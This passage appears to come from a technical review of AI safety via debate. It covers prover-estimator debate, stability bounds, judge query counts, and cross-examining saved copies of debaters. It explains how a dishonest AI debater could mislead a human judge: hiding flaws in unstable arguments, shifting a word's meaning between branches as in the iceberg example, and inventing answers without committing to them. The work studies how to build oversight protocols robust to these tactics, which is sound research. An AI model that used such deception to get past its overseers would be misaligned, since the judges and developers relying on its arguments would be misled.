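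Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither of them knows which it is. Bob says each is 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She gains almost nothing, so Bob can win without finding the flaw.

Bob can use the same method against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion needs all of them. Bob can claim that exactly one is false and that each of the ten is equally likely to be it. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, so Alice has no large error to point to.

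The protocol therefore gives Alice a guarantee only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ, such that if each subclaim's probability of error is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε. For the argument with ten essential subclaims, ρ is 10. If ρ is much smaller than the branching factor b, developers need only about ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, compared with b^d when Bob picks subclaims at random.

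If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true answer, she loses. The designers accept this because the judge can't tell true and false unstable arguments apart, and they would rather reject both. Bob can still defeat false answers on average when an argument is unstable.

This protection requires a lot of computation from Bob. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3b), where b is the number of subclaims at each step. The factor is about a billion with ten subclaims and more than 10^89 with 99, so the result is useful only when each step has a few subclaims.

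Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good strategy exists for Bob by describing a procedure that would produce it, but the procedure needs access to the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. The strategy also depends on how Alice plays, and it works on average over many questions, so it can fail on particular ones. Three of the researchers found an error in the original proof's definition of stability and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

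### A majority vote of 99 papers

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Their example is a claim that some statistical modelling assumption is justified. The debaters agree in advance to accept the claim if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim.

If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers those are, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of picking one of them at random from the 66.

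If Alice had said that 50 papers support the assumption, a single false one would overturn the result, and Bob would have a one in 50 chance of picking it. If the claim needed all 99 papers to be right, his chance would be one in 99.

Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the inverse of the chance that Bob can guarantee himself. The table shows how it changes in a three-level tree with 99 subclaims under each claim, if every step has the same form:

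| What Alice says | False papers needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and all 99 support it | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| A majority is enough, and 80 support it | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| A majority is enough, and 66 support it | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| A majority is enough, and 50 support it | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must support it, and they do | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

Li and colleagues round the case of two thirds to ρ = 4, which makes the last figure 64.

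The general definition covers any rule for combining subclaims. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets these conditions is ρ. Bob uses weights with this total and picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form a sensitive set, so their weights add up to at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

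With these weights, Bob checks the claims that matter most more often. Suppose the conclusion also requires that the 99 papers are the right ones to count. This extra claim gets a weight of 1, because it can overturn the conclusion on its own, and each of the 66 papers gets 1/17. The weights add up to about 4.9, so Bob checks the extra claim about 20% of the time and any particular paper about 1% of the time.

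A full debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the root claim.
2. She breaks it into subclaims and says which are true. If her answers don't add up to her conclusion, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for this step. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and they repeat the process on that subclaim.
5. At the bottom, the judge decides the leaf claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

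If her first answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of staying on a false claim at each level. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least ρ^-d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is at least one debate in 64. If every subclaim had to hold, the bound would be one in 970,299.

A single debate catches a false answer only one time in 64, so the debate has to be repeated. In this example, about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching one. The judge decides one leaf claim in each debate, or about 190 out of nearly a million. Li and colleagues show that on the order of ρ^d log n debates, where n is the length of the question, are enough to make the chance of missing a false answer very small.

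This is a large saving, but it isn't the exponential saving of the prime debate, where doubling the range added one round and the judge still tested one number. Each extra level here makes the tree 99 times larger and multiplies the number of debates by four. At a depth of 10, the judge would need about a million debates, on average, to get one that Alice could expect to lose. Li and colleagues describe the improvement over searching the whole tree as polynomial in the usual case, where depth grows with the logarithm of n.

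Bob also no longer needs to know anything about the papers, because he only calculates the weights and rolls dice. This makes honesty easier to reward than in prover-estimator debate. If Alice's answer is true and has a suitable argument, she can win whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob's random choices work on every question and against any strategy she uses, as long as they repeat the debate often enough.

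The limit on ρ still excludes some true answers. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice loses unless she can find a different argument. Li and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on fuzzy judgments and would change if one of them were wrong. That seems right for a scientific literature split 50 to 49, but it is less convincing for a mathematical proof, which needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Neither method would suit a contract well, because every clause has to be right and no proof checker can tell whether it is.

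### Why another protocol can't do better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. To make checking as easy as possible, they let an honest Bob work with the judge and show both of them the whole tree in advance. Bob and the judge still need on the order of ρ^d queries to human judgment.

Suppose all the leaf claims are true, and Bob and the judge together ask about m of them. There is always a set of leaf claims that would change the answer at the root if they were all false, and that the m questions have at most an m/ρ^d chance of touching. If the questions miss this set, Bob and the judge can't tell whether its claims are all true or all false. To be right 95% of the time when ρ^d is 64, they need to ask at least 58 questions. For the tree of 10,000 leaf claims that must all be true, they need at least 9,000.

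This doesn't contradict the single human query in doubly-efficient debate, because the bound also counts Bob's queries. Each time Bob predicts what a human would say about a leaf claim, he makes a query, and in doubly-efficient debate he makes nearly all of them. Someone still has to do the search, but Bob can do it and leave the judge one leaf claim to check if he can predict human verdicts reliably and has time to make all the predictions. If he can't, the judge has to do the search.

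The bound assumes that human judgment is a black box, meaning that we can learn about it only by asking a question and seeing the answer. It also assumes that every leaf has a different question. If all the leaves had the same question, one answer would determine the result of the whole tree.

When the judge is a computer program, researchers can get around the limit by using the program's code. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work for people, because someone would have to read the code that implements human judgment. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi get around the limit by assuming instead that the answers follow a simple algebraic formula, a low-degree polynomial. The answers to different questions are then related, so a verifier can check many together. It is hard to see why human verdicts on contracts or research papers would follow such a formula.

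Chen, Kalai and Xi also consider robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. A verifier can spot-check these with a proof from one AI system and no opponent. The result covers computations that the parties specify in full at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her tree as the debate goes on. But it suggests that the arguments the new debate protocols handle best are also the ones that least need an opponent. Bob is most valuable when one false claim out of thousands would change the answer, and how much effort the judge saves then depends on whether Bob can find that claim.

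## The smallest number of bits a judge must check

If Bob can always find Alice's false claim, the judge may need to look at very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out the smallest number of bits the judge must check in *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026).

In this model, a question has an input of n bits and an answer of 0 or 1. Alice always argues for 0 and Bob for 1, unlike in the 2018 game, where the sides weren't fixed. Both see the whole input, and they take turns adding bits to a transcript. The judge then makes queries, each of which looks at one bit of the input or the transcript, and can choose each query after seeing the results of the earlier ones.

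The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of queries a judge needs so that, on every input, the debater arguing for the correct answer can win whatever the opponent writes.

For example, a judge working alone has to read every bit of a million-bit string to tell whether it contains an odd number of 1s, because changing any one bit changes the answer. With a debate, 23 queries are enough.

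### Walking down a circuit

Both of the paper's protocols start from a circuit, a computation drawn as a network of gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from an input bit to the final output.

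Here is a circuit of size 3 and depth 2:

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄)

Suppose the input is 1001. Both OR gates output 1, so the answer is 1, but Alice says it is 0. The debate starts at the final gate and works back:

1. If the AND gate outputs 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0. Alice points to the second OR gate.
2. Bob says that this OR gate outputs 1, so at least one of its inputs must be 1. He points to x₄.
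3. The judge reads x₄, finds a 1 and decides for Bob.

Alice would also have lost if she had pointed to the first OR gate, because Bob could have replied with x₁. If the input had been 1000, she could have won by pointing to the second gate, where Bob would have found only zeros.

The judge makes three queries, one each for Alice's choice, Bob's choice and an input bit. In general, the number of queries is the circuit's depth plus 1. Each choice is only "left" or "right", so the judge has to read all of them to find where the path ends. This is the one-path debate from the holiday example, with every statement reduced to a single bit.

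### Pointing to an error

The other protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination, applies the idea behind doubly-efficient debate to a circuit. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, Alice's value for its output and the values of its two inputs.

If Alice writes 1 for the final gate, she has conceded, and Bob can win by pointing to it. If she writes 0 when the answer is 1, at least one gate's value must not follow from its inputs, because if every value did, the final one would be right. In the small example, she might write 0 for the second OR gate. Bob names that gate, and the judge sees that one of its inputs is 1.

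Naming a gate takes log₂(size) bits, and the judge reads three more bits to check it, for a total of log₂(size) + 3 queries. The small circuit has three gates, so naming one takes two bits and the judge makes five queries. That is more than the walk takes, and more than reading all four input bits.

The result is very different for a circuit with 2^20 gates, about a million, and a depth of 1,000:

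| | Walking down the circuit | Pointing to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the judge queries | 1,001 | 23 |
| Bits the debaters write | 1,000 | 1,048,596 |

Pointing to an error never requires the judge to make many more queries than walking does. A circuit of depth D has fewer than 2^D gates, so a gate's number takes at most D bits, and the judge makes at most D + 3 queries instead of D + 1. Pointing saves the most queries when a circuit is deep but has few gates for its depth, like a long chain of reasoning.

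To determine whether the number of 1s is odd, a circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each gate outputs 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A million bits need 999,999 gates, and 20 bits are enough to identify one, which gives the total of 23 queries.

### Why the judge needs about 20 queries

No protocol can do much better than this. The judge's first query always goes to the same place. The second can go to one of two places, depending on the first answer, and the third to one of four. So across all possible debates, a judge who makes ℓ queries can look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 places.

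If every input bit can affect the answer, each bit must be one of the places the judge might check. Otherwise, changing that bit could change the correct answer without the judge noticing. So for n input bits, the judge needs more than log n queries. With a million bits, 19 queries allow for only 524,287 possible places, so the judge needs at least 20.

Choosing queries at random barely reduces the number a judge needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who does so, and may be wrong a third of the time, still needs at least log n − 3 queries for n bits, or at least 17 for a million bits.

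The proof uses two inputs that differ in a single bit and have different correct answers, along with a transcript in which Alice plays honestly for one input and Bob plays honestly for the other. The transcript is the same for both inputs, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading the bit that differs. If that bit is equally likely to be any of the n, a judge with fewer than log n − 3 queries misses it at least seven times in eight. The judge must then guess and is wrong half the time, so the total error is at least 7/16, which is more than a third.

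### Harder questions

The main theorem extends the logarithmic count to much harder questions. It states that a judge can decide a question with O(log n) queries, or at most a constant times log n, exactly when the question is in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the computer an advice string of polynomial length, which is the same for every input of a given length.

The proof that O(log n) queries are enough starts with an ordinary debate in which a polynomial-time judge reads everything. This judge's work can be written as a circuit. After the debate, Alice writes down every gate of that circuit to show that the judge would have decided for her, and Bob points to a faulty gate. A new judge checks only this gate. If the old judge's circuit had m gates, the new judge makes log m + 3 queries and can ignore almost the whole debate.

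In the other direction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge with so few queries can't decide anything outside PSPACE/poly. If a judge makes a·log n queries, fewer than n^a places in the input and transcript can ever affect its decision. The debaters can leave out any round the judge never looks at. Even if later moves depend on that round, the honest debater can imagine a reply and carry on as if the opponent had made it. The shortened debate has polynomial length, and a table of where the judge looks next fits into the advice.

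For an input of n = 1,000,000 bits, the protocol guarantees that the judge checks at most 23 bits if the circuit has n gates, 43 if it has n² and 63 if it has n³. The paper concludes that such an input needs "only around 20 queries", whatever the complexity of the problem, but 20 is the lower bound. For a problem in PSPACE, the relevant circuit is the old judge's, and the theorem guarantees only that its size is polynomial. Harder questions can therefore require the judge to check more bits, though this makes little practical difference, since 63 bits would fit into eight characters of text.

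No one knows whether they need more queries. Log(size) + 3 queries are always enough, so a proof that some problem in NP needs log n + 6 would also prove that its circuits have at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n. For a million-bit input, log n + 6 is about 26, so even a proof that one specific problem in NP needs 26 queries would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

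### What a query leaves out

The definition counts only the bits the judge looks at, so it assumes the judge already knows the circuit. When Bob names gate 699,051, the judge has to know whether it is an AND or an OR gate and where its inputs come from. A table with this information for 2^20 gates would take about 45 million bits. The judge could look up a single entry, but would have to trust whoever wrote the table.

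*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in a protocol with one AI system and no opponent. Two circuits that differ in one gate can give different outputs on the same input, so a verifier who hasn't studied the circuit in advance must read all of it. In the paper's protocol, the verifier reads the circuit once and reuses the work for many inputs. If the circuit has a short description, such as "combine the bits in pairs", the verifier doesn't need to read it all in advance. An argument about one particular contract has no such description, and the judge may never use it again.

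The judge also has to know what each bit stands for. Suppose every gate represents a claim of 20 words and its value indicates whether the claim is true. To check a gate, the judge must read three claims, or 60 words, but the measure counts only three bits. Sixty words is still very little, and the number doesn't grow with the circuit, provided that the judge can understand the three claims without reading others. The measure also doesn't count the work of learning what the terms in those claims mean.

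Counting bits also ignores the work of finding each one, so the judge can jump straight to one value among a trillion. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) limits memory and coin flips instead. It shows that a judge with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin flips can check debates about any problem in P, if there is no limit on time.

Finally, the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that a check that takes an algorithm little computation can still be hard for a person. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several checks and may carry out any of them incorrectly. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail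 and leaves less effort for the other checks.

Fewer queries give the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. A judge who gets each query right 99% of the time, independently, has a 79% chance of getting all 23 right. With the 1,001 queries of the longer walk, the chance is less than one in 20,000. But this comparison assumes that all queries are equally difficult, and a single gate in a real argument could be harder to judge than many simple turns.

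### Open questions and later answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the mathematical questions of whether anyone can prove a stronger lower bound, whether other tools from the study of communication would give better protocols, and whether a third debater would reduce the number of queries. Their other open questions are about how the result applies to real debates.

The proof for PSPACE requires Alice to write out the judge's own circuit, which she can't do if the debaters can't see how the judge works. Nobody has such a circuit for a human judge, and debaters may be unable to use one for a large language model.

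Lechner and colleagues studied debaters who don't know the judge's rule and have to learn it from verdicts. They counted the debaters' wrong answers during training, so their results don't show how many queries the judge needs. But they found that for some problems, debaters who would make d mistakes with a perfect judge make at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gets k verdicts wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the right answers apart from k false ones, the false answers add only about k mistakes in the long run. Saving the judge's time could therefore do more harm than good if it makes the verdicts even slightly less reliable.

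Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ask whether the logarithmic count still holds when the debaters have limited computing power. Li and colleagues partly answered this with a bound on the total number of queries that Bob and the judge need. Under this bound, the judge can make few queries only if Bob can do the rest of the search.

When a robust computation depends on human judgments, the single-AI protocols of *How to Avoid Debate* and of Guan and colleagues need only about 1/ε of those judgments, where ε is the fraction of wrong judgments that the result can withstand. This number doesn't grow with the size of the computation. But the verifier in Guan and colleagues' protocol reads the whole input, so its total running time is still nearly proportional to the input's length.

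The most practical question is whether debates between real language models show logarithmic scaling, but the later debate experiments measured other things. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives a weak judge better training labels. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the judge evaluates the complete transcript, so there is no smaller number of queries to count. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports verdict accuracy.

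The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Guan and colleagues, who tested their protocol without an opponent or a language model. A small image classifier stood in for human judgment. It saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and said whether they looked like, for example, a 5. The computation took a majority vote over many such views of the same image. One program carried it out, and another checked the result:

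| Views in the vote | Classifier queries by the checker | Checker's time, compared with computing the whole vote |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 4 times as long |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The number of queries hardly changes because the votes were about equally robust at every size. Overturning a typical result would have taken false answers on about 31% of the views. So if the claimed result is wrong, each random check has at least a 31% chance of exposing the error, and about 76 checks reduce the risk of missing it to roughly one in two trillion.

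With a million views, the checker made nearly 14,000 times fewer queries than the full computation but took four times as long, because of the protocol's other steps. It became faster only above about seven million views. This comparison understates the benefit of making fewer queries, because the classifier's answers were stored in advance and each took a fraction of a nanosecond to look up. If each answer were a human judgment that took a minute, 76 queries would take 76 minutes, while judging all 256 views in the smallest vote would take more than four hours.

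But the experiment doesn't show that the checker needed the other program, because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the checker could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views on its own. Their protocol becomes useful when a computation does more than count the answers, or uses early answers to decide what to ask next, and their test did neither.

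## What a judge must know to understand a leaf claim

Suppose a debate about prime numbers ends with the claim "there are 2 primes between 5 and 10". The claim is true if "between" includes 5, because 5 and 7 are both prime, and false otherwise. A judge who sees only this leaf claim can't decide it, even though the arithmetic is trivial.

Barnes and colleagues used this claim in an example to explain the rules of their debates at OpenAI. The judge lacks a definition here, but a leaf claim can also depend on its ancestor claims, source material and background concepts. Some of this context is much harder to supply than the rest.

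### Definitions, ancestors, sources and concepts

A missing definition is often easy to add. In the prime example, "more than 5 and at most 10" would be enough.

The judge learns from the ancestor claims what the leaf is meant to support. Daniel Filan used himself as an example in a 2021 interview with Beth Barnes on his AI safety podcast, AXRP. Filan was born in Australia, has Australian citizenship and lives in the United States. The claim "Filan is Australian" is true, but it misleadingly supports a claim about where he lives. A judge can't notice this without reading the claim that the leaf supports.

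A leaf claim may even be unrelated to the root claim. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. In the transcript they print, the first subclaim doesn't properly represent the root claim, and the leaf claim isn't directly related to that subclaim. A judge could decide such a leaf correctly and learn nothing about the root. Stronger models may well stay on topic, but the judge has to read the ancestor claims to know whether they did.

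Source material is whatever the claim refers to. Irving and colleagues imagine the question "Should we interview Eve?", which comes with Eve's résumé and links to past work. Anyone can understand a leaf claim such as "Eve has led a project before", but to check it the judge needs to see the relevant line of the résumé, which a debater can quote. Barnes and colleagues tried similar debates, where the judge saw only short quotes from a text. They then moved to physics puzzles, partly because those depend on concepts that judges find unfamiliar and confusing.

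Background concepts are harder to quote. "The iceberg displaces its own weight of water" is a short sentence, but someone who has never learned how floating works can't tell whether it is true or why it matters. A dictionary definition of "displaces" wouldn't help them much.

### Checking a proof without knowing the words

Irving and colleagues considered whether a judge could manage without the background concepts. They imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that this lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of the words in these mean, so the debate continues until only one short inference is in dispute:

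1. The free functor from sets to groups is a forgetful functor's left adjoint.
2. Forgetful functors are unique.
3. Left adjoints are unique.
4. So this free functor is unique.

The terms come from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Alice and Bob agree on the first three lines, but Alice says the fourth is false. A judge who knows basic mathematics but no category theory can still see that she is wrong, because the argument has a familiar form. For example, if a village has one baker, the baker has one eldest child, and the mayor is the baker's eldest child, then the village has one mayor.

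Alice can't go back and reject line 2 or line 3, because she opened the debate by saying that Lemma 23.8 was the *first* mistake in the proof, and so accepted everything before it. The judge must remember this opening claim to hold her to it. The judge doesn't need to understand the concepts here, but still needs to know the ancestor claims.

Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether you already believe its conclusion. Unfamiliar words might even reduce this bias, since few people have prior beliefs about subjects like functors.

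Still, they expected the example to make readers uneasy, and they shared that unease. They didn't know whether people are good at checking logical statements that contain words they don't understand. They also asked whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but is flawed, without the opponent pointing it out.

Their own example shows how this could happen. Mathematicians call left adjoints unique because any two left adjoints of the same functor are equivalent, though not necessarily identical. The inference works if "unique" has this meaning in every line. But if Alice takes the word to mean "exactly one" in line 4, she is right that line 4 is false, while line 3 is still true in the usual sense. A judge who checks only the form can't tell whether the word has changed its meaning.

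Long debates cause a similar problem. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this is enough to decide everything in PSPACE, provided that each statement has a manageable length. Similarly, someone watching a game of Go can check that each move is legal. But Irving and colleagues thought people would find it unnatural to judge a debate while understanding so little of it at a time, and might make more mistakes. They would accept a debate that ends with a justified admission of ignorance, but successful lies "could be disastrous".

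### The 2019 rules

Barnes and colleagues gave their judges the whole path. By the end of 2019, each round of their debates worked like this:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each makes an argument of 2 to 4 supporting claims. The argument can have at most 250 characters, including the claim or objection at the top.
2. The debaters object to each other's arguments, again in at most 250 characters. They can object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
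3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The researchers had no settled way of choosing it, so they let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test harder.

The debate ends when it reaches a depth limit or when no challenged objections remain. The judge then receives all the rounds in one document. The judge should concentrate on the final round, but may need the earlier ones to understand its claims.

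In the prime debate, the judge needs an earlier round to understand Alice's last claim. Alice says there are 9 primes up to 20, then 5 primes up to 10, then 2 primes between 5 and 10. The true figures for the first two are 8 and 4. Whether the third is true depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. In the earlier round, Alice reaches 5 primes up to 10 by adding 2 more to the 3 primes up to 5, which are 2, 3 and 5. She has already counted 5, so "between 5 and 10" can't include it. That leaves only 7, so her last claim is false.

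A judge under these rules decides one leaf but can't skip straight to the bottom of the path.

To save characters, debaters could label pieces of text with numbers and then write, for example, that (3) implies that (4) displaces more water than (5). The judge could trust that each number referred to the right text, but still had to look up all three.

Some leaf claims are about their ancestors. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false. They added a question to every round that asks which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. If a debate ends on this question, the judge has to read both the supporting claims and the answers they support, because the dispute is about how these fit together.

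The root question needed context too, because the physics puzzles were sometimes ambiguous. Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", a person who knew about as much physics as the judge, and the debaters could ask this person what the puzzle meant. The question-definer saw neither the debate nor the solution, and so couldn't adjust the meaning to favour one side.

### Two meanings of "the iceberg"

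Even with the whole path in front of them, judges had trouble with words that changed their meaning between branches. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. Barnes and colleagues describe a debater, here called Alice, who argued as follows:

1. When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases.
2. If its displacement increases, the water spills over.

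Suppose the iceberg contains 90 kg of ice. Ignoring the weight of the air, it displaces 90 litres of water, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water. Say 60 of those litres are ice and 30 are air. When the air escapes, water fills the bubble, and the ice sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the surface. The ice alone now displaces 90 litres instead of 60, but the iceberg as a whole displaced 90 litres all along, so the water level doesn't change and Alice is wrong.

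Her argument sounds right because "the iceberg" has two meanings:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |
| Only the ice | Yes | Not necessarily |

If Bob attacks the premise, Alice says she meant only the ice. If he attacks the inference, she says she meant the ice and the air. She can defend either one, but no single meaning makes both true. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

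The trick is easier when the judge reads only one path, because the premise and the inference are on different branches. Barnes told Filan that a judge who sees the phrase in one context can easily read it one way and not realise that this reading conflicts with how the phrase is used in another. A judge who read Alice's defence of both halves would have a better chance of noticing the conflict.

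Bob can point out the switch by saying that Alice first needed the total amount of displaced water to increase and is now defending only an increase in what the ice displaces. Barnes and colleagues' suggested wording for this takes 222 of his 250 characters and refers back to an earlier round, so the judge has to compare two passages. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly simple concepts.

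The judge can't just rule against whoever is ambiguous, because an honest debater can't exclude every unintended reading in 250 characters and still make an argument. For example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could reasonably refer to the volume of ice under water or to the water that the ice pushes aside by its weight. It could also include the air that the iceberg displaces above the surface.

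### A state too large to describe

If a phrase has only two meanings, Bob can ask which one Alice intends. Barnes and colleagues were more concerned about concepts that nobody could define precisely in the amount of text a judge can read. They gave a formal version of this concern, based on the halving debates about long computations.

In those debates, Alice stated the computer's exact state halfway through a run, and the judge could read it. Now suppose a single state is larger than the whole transcript. Alice can then only describe it, and many states will fit her description. If a state has a million bits and her description fixes 1,000 of them, 2^999,000 states fit.

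Alice claims a false final state and describes a midpoint. The known starting state leads to one exact midpoint, and Alice's final state requires a different one. In this round, Bob can ask her for a bit where the two midpoints differ and tell from her answer which half of the computation to challenge.

One or two rounds later, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all only descriptions. Exponentially many midpoints may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. Bob can then no longer find the faulty half with a polynomial number of questions. Alice can keep giving whatever answers suit her, because she has never had to commit to a particular state.

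### Questioning a copy of Alice

Barnes and colleagues responded by letting Bob cross-examine a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater immediately after it makes a statement, so the copy has no information about what happened later.

Bob asks about something Alice wrote instead of making an argument, and a copy of Alice from the moment she wrote it replies. The question and the reply can each be at most 200 characters. Bob can ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which reply to show the judge.

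In the iceberg debate, he asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. There are several possibilities:

- The copies usually reply "only the ice". Bob attacks the inference.
- The copies usually reply "the ice and the air". Bob attacks the premise.
- The copies give different replies. Bob shows the judge the contradiction. If each reply were equally likely, ten copies would all agree only once in 512 attempts.
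- The copies refuse to choose. Bob rewords the question, and if they still avoid it, he shows the judge an evasive reply.

In the prime debate, the copy defines "between 5 and 10" as more than 5 and at most 10. Bob then challenges the claim that there are 2 primes in that range. If the copy had included 5, he would have challenged the total instead, because Alice would be counting 5 twice.

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. Barnes told Filan this was unworkable because nobody can list everything they might have to say to an opponent looking for gaps. A suggestion from Chelsea Voss led to the copies. With them, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it. Debaters don't have to write out every definition, because a copy can supply any definition Bob asks for.

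This saves the judge a lot of reading, but Barnes and colleagues slightly overstate the saving when they describe cross-examination as using none of the judge's time. The judge never sees the questions that Bob keeps to himself, but an exchange that Bob shows the judge replaces an argument and can have 400 characters instead of 250.

Cross-examination can also mean questioning independent copies that can't communicate, which is how Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it in their work on doubly-efficient debate. But in the 2026 paper on query counts, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the word for pointing to an error, and their definition doesn't mention copies.

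The earlier paper's bound on the judge's time also accounts for context. The time grows with l log T, where T is the number of steps in the computation and l is the length of a question put to human judgment. If a question makes sense only after several pages of definitions, those pages count toward l.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, copies also let debate settle harder problems, up to those in NEXP, the exponential version of NP. A computer can check a proposed solution to a NEXP problem in exponential time, but the solution may be exponentially long, so the debaters couldn't put it in a transcript. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and theorists generally believe it is larger.

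For example, suppose a short program describes a map with 2^n regions by computing whether any given pair of them shares a border. Alice says the map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. If n is 1,000, she can't write down every region's colour.

Without copies, she can invent colours as she goes along. If Bob asks about two neighbouring regions, she gives them different colours, whatever she said or would have said about the rest of the map. With copies, Bob asks one for the colour of the first region and another for the colour of the second. Neither copy knows the other's question, so each can base its answer only on the region it was asked about.

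If Alice's replies are consistent, she has in effect coloured the whole map in advance. When three colours aren't enough, every such colouring gives two neighbouring regions the same colour, and Bob names them. If her replies vary, he asks several copies about the same region and shows that they disagree. The judge only needs to see two regions and their colours and check that the regions share a border.

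The same method works for states too large to describe. If copies of Alice from the start of the debate would usually give the same reply about any bit of any state, Bob can act as if she had written all the states down. He follows the error to a single step of the computation, which involves only a few bits. If Alice stands by her earlier replies about those bits, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob shows the judge what the copies said.

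Isolation between teammates has the same effect in ordinary games. Copies of Alice are like teammates who must tell the same story without talking to each other. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture places team games with hidden information and a polynomial number of moves in NEXP. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* ranks alignment proposals by complexity class, and likewise puts ordinary debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP.

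### What cross-examination assumes

Bob can pick the right half of the argument only if he can predict the replies of Alice's copies. Barnes and colleagues assume he can because the debaters are copies of the same model and each knows everything the other knows. A commenter on their post objected that two copies of a person, each given a separate puzzle, would concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. A reply suggested that the debaters could share activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Irving and colleagues had proposed something similar, partly because it should let each debater easily discover the other's deliberate lies.

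The NEXP result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the map example, Bob has to find two clashing neighbours among 2^n regions. Copies force Alice to have a consistent colouring, but they don't help Bob search it. This is why Barnes and Christiano concluded that, for debaters with limited computing power, cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

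Training could also be unstable, because Alice wants her copies to agree with each other but doesn't want Bob, who is also a copy of her, to predict what they will say. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose if they make different moves but have no secret way to coordinate. They think the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, which would undermine the argument that optimal play is honest.

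Bob's freedom to choose among the replies can also hurt an honest Alice. If her copies misspeak 5% of the time, he has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad reply from ten questions, and that could be the one the judge sees. Rules for judging would have to distinguish slips like this from a real change of meaning.

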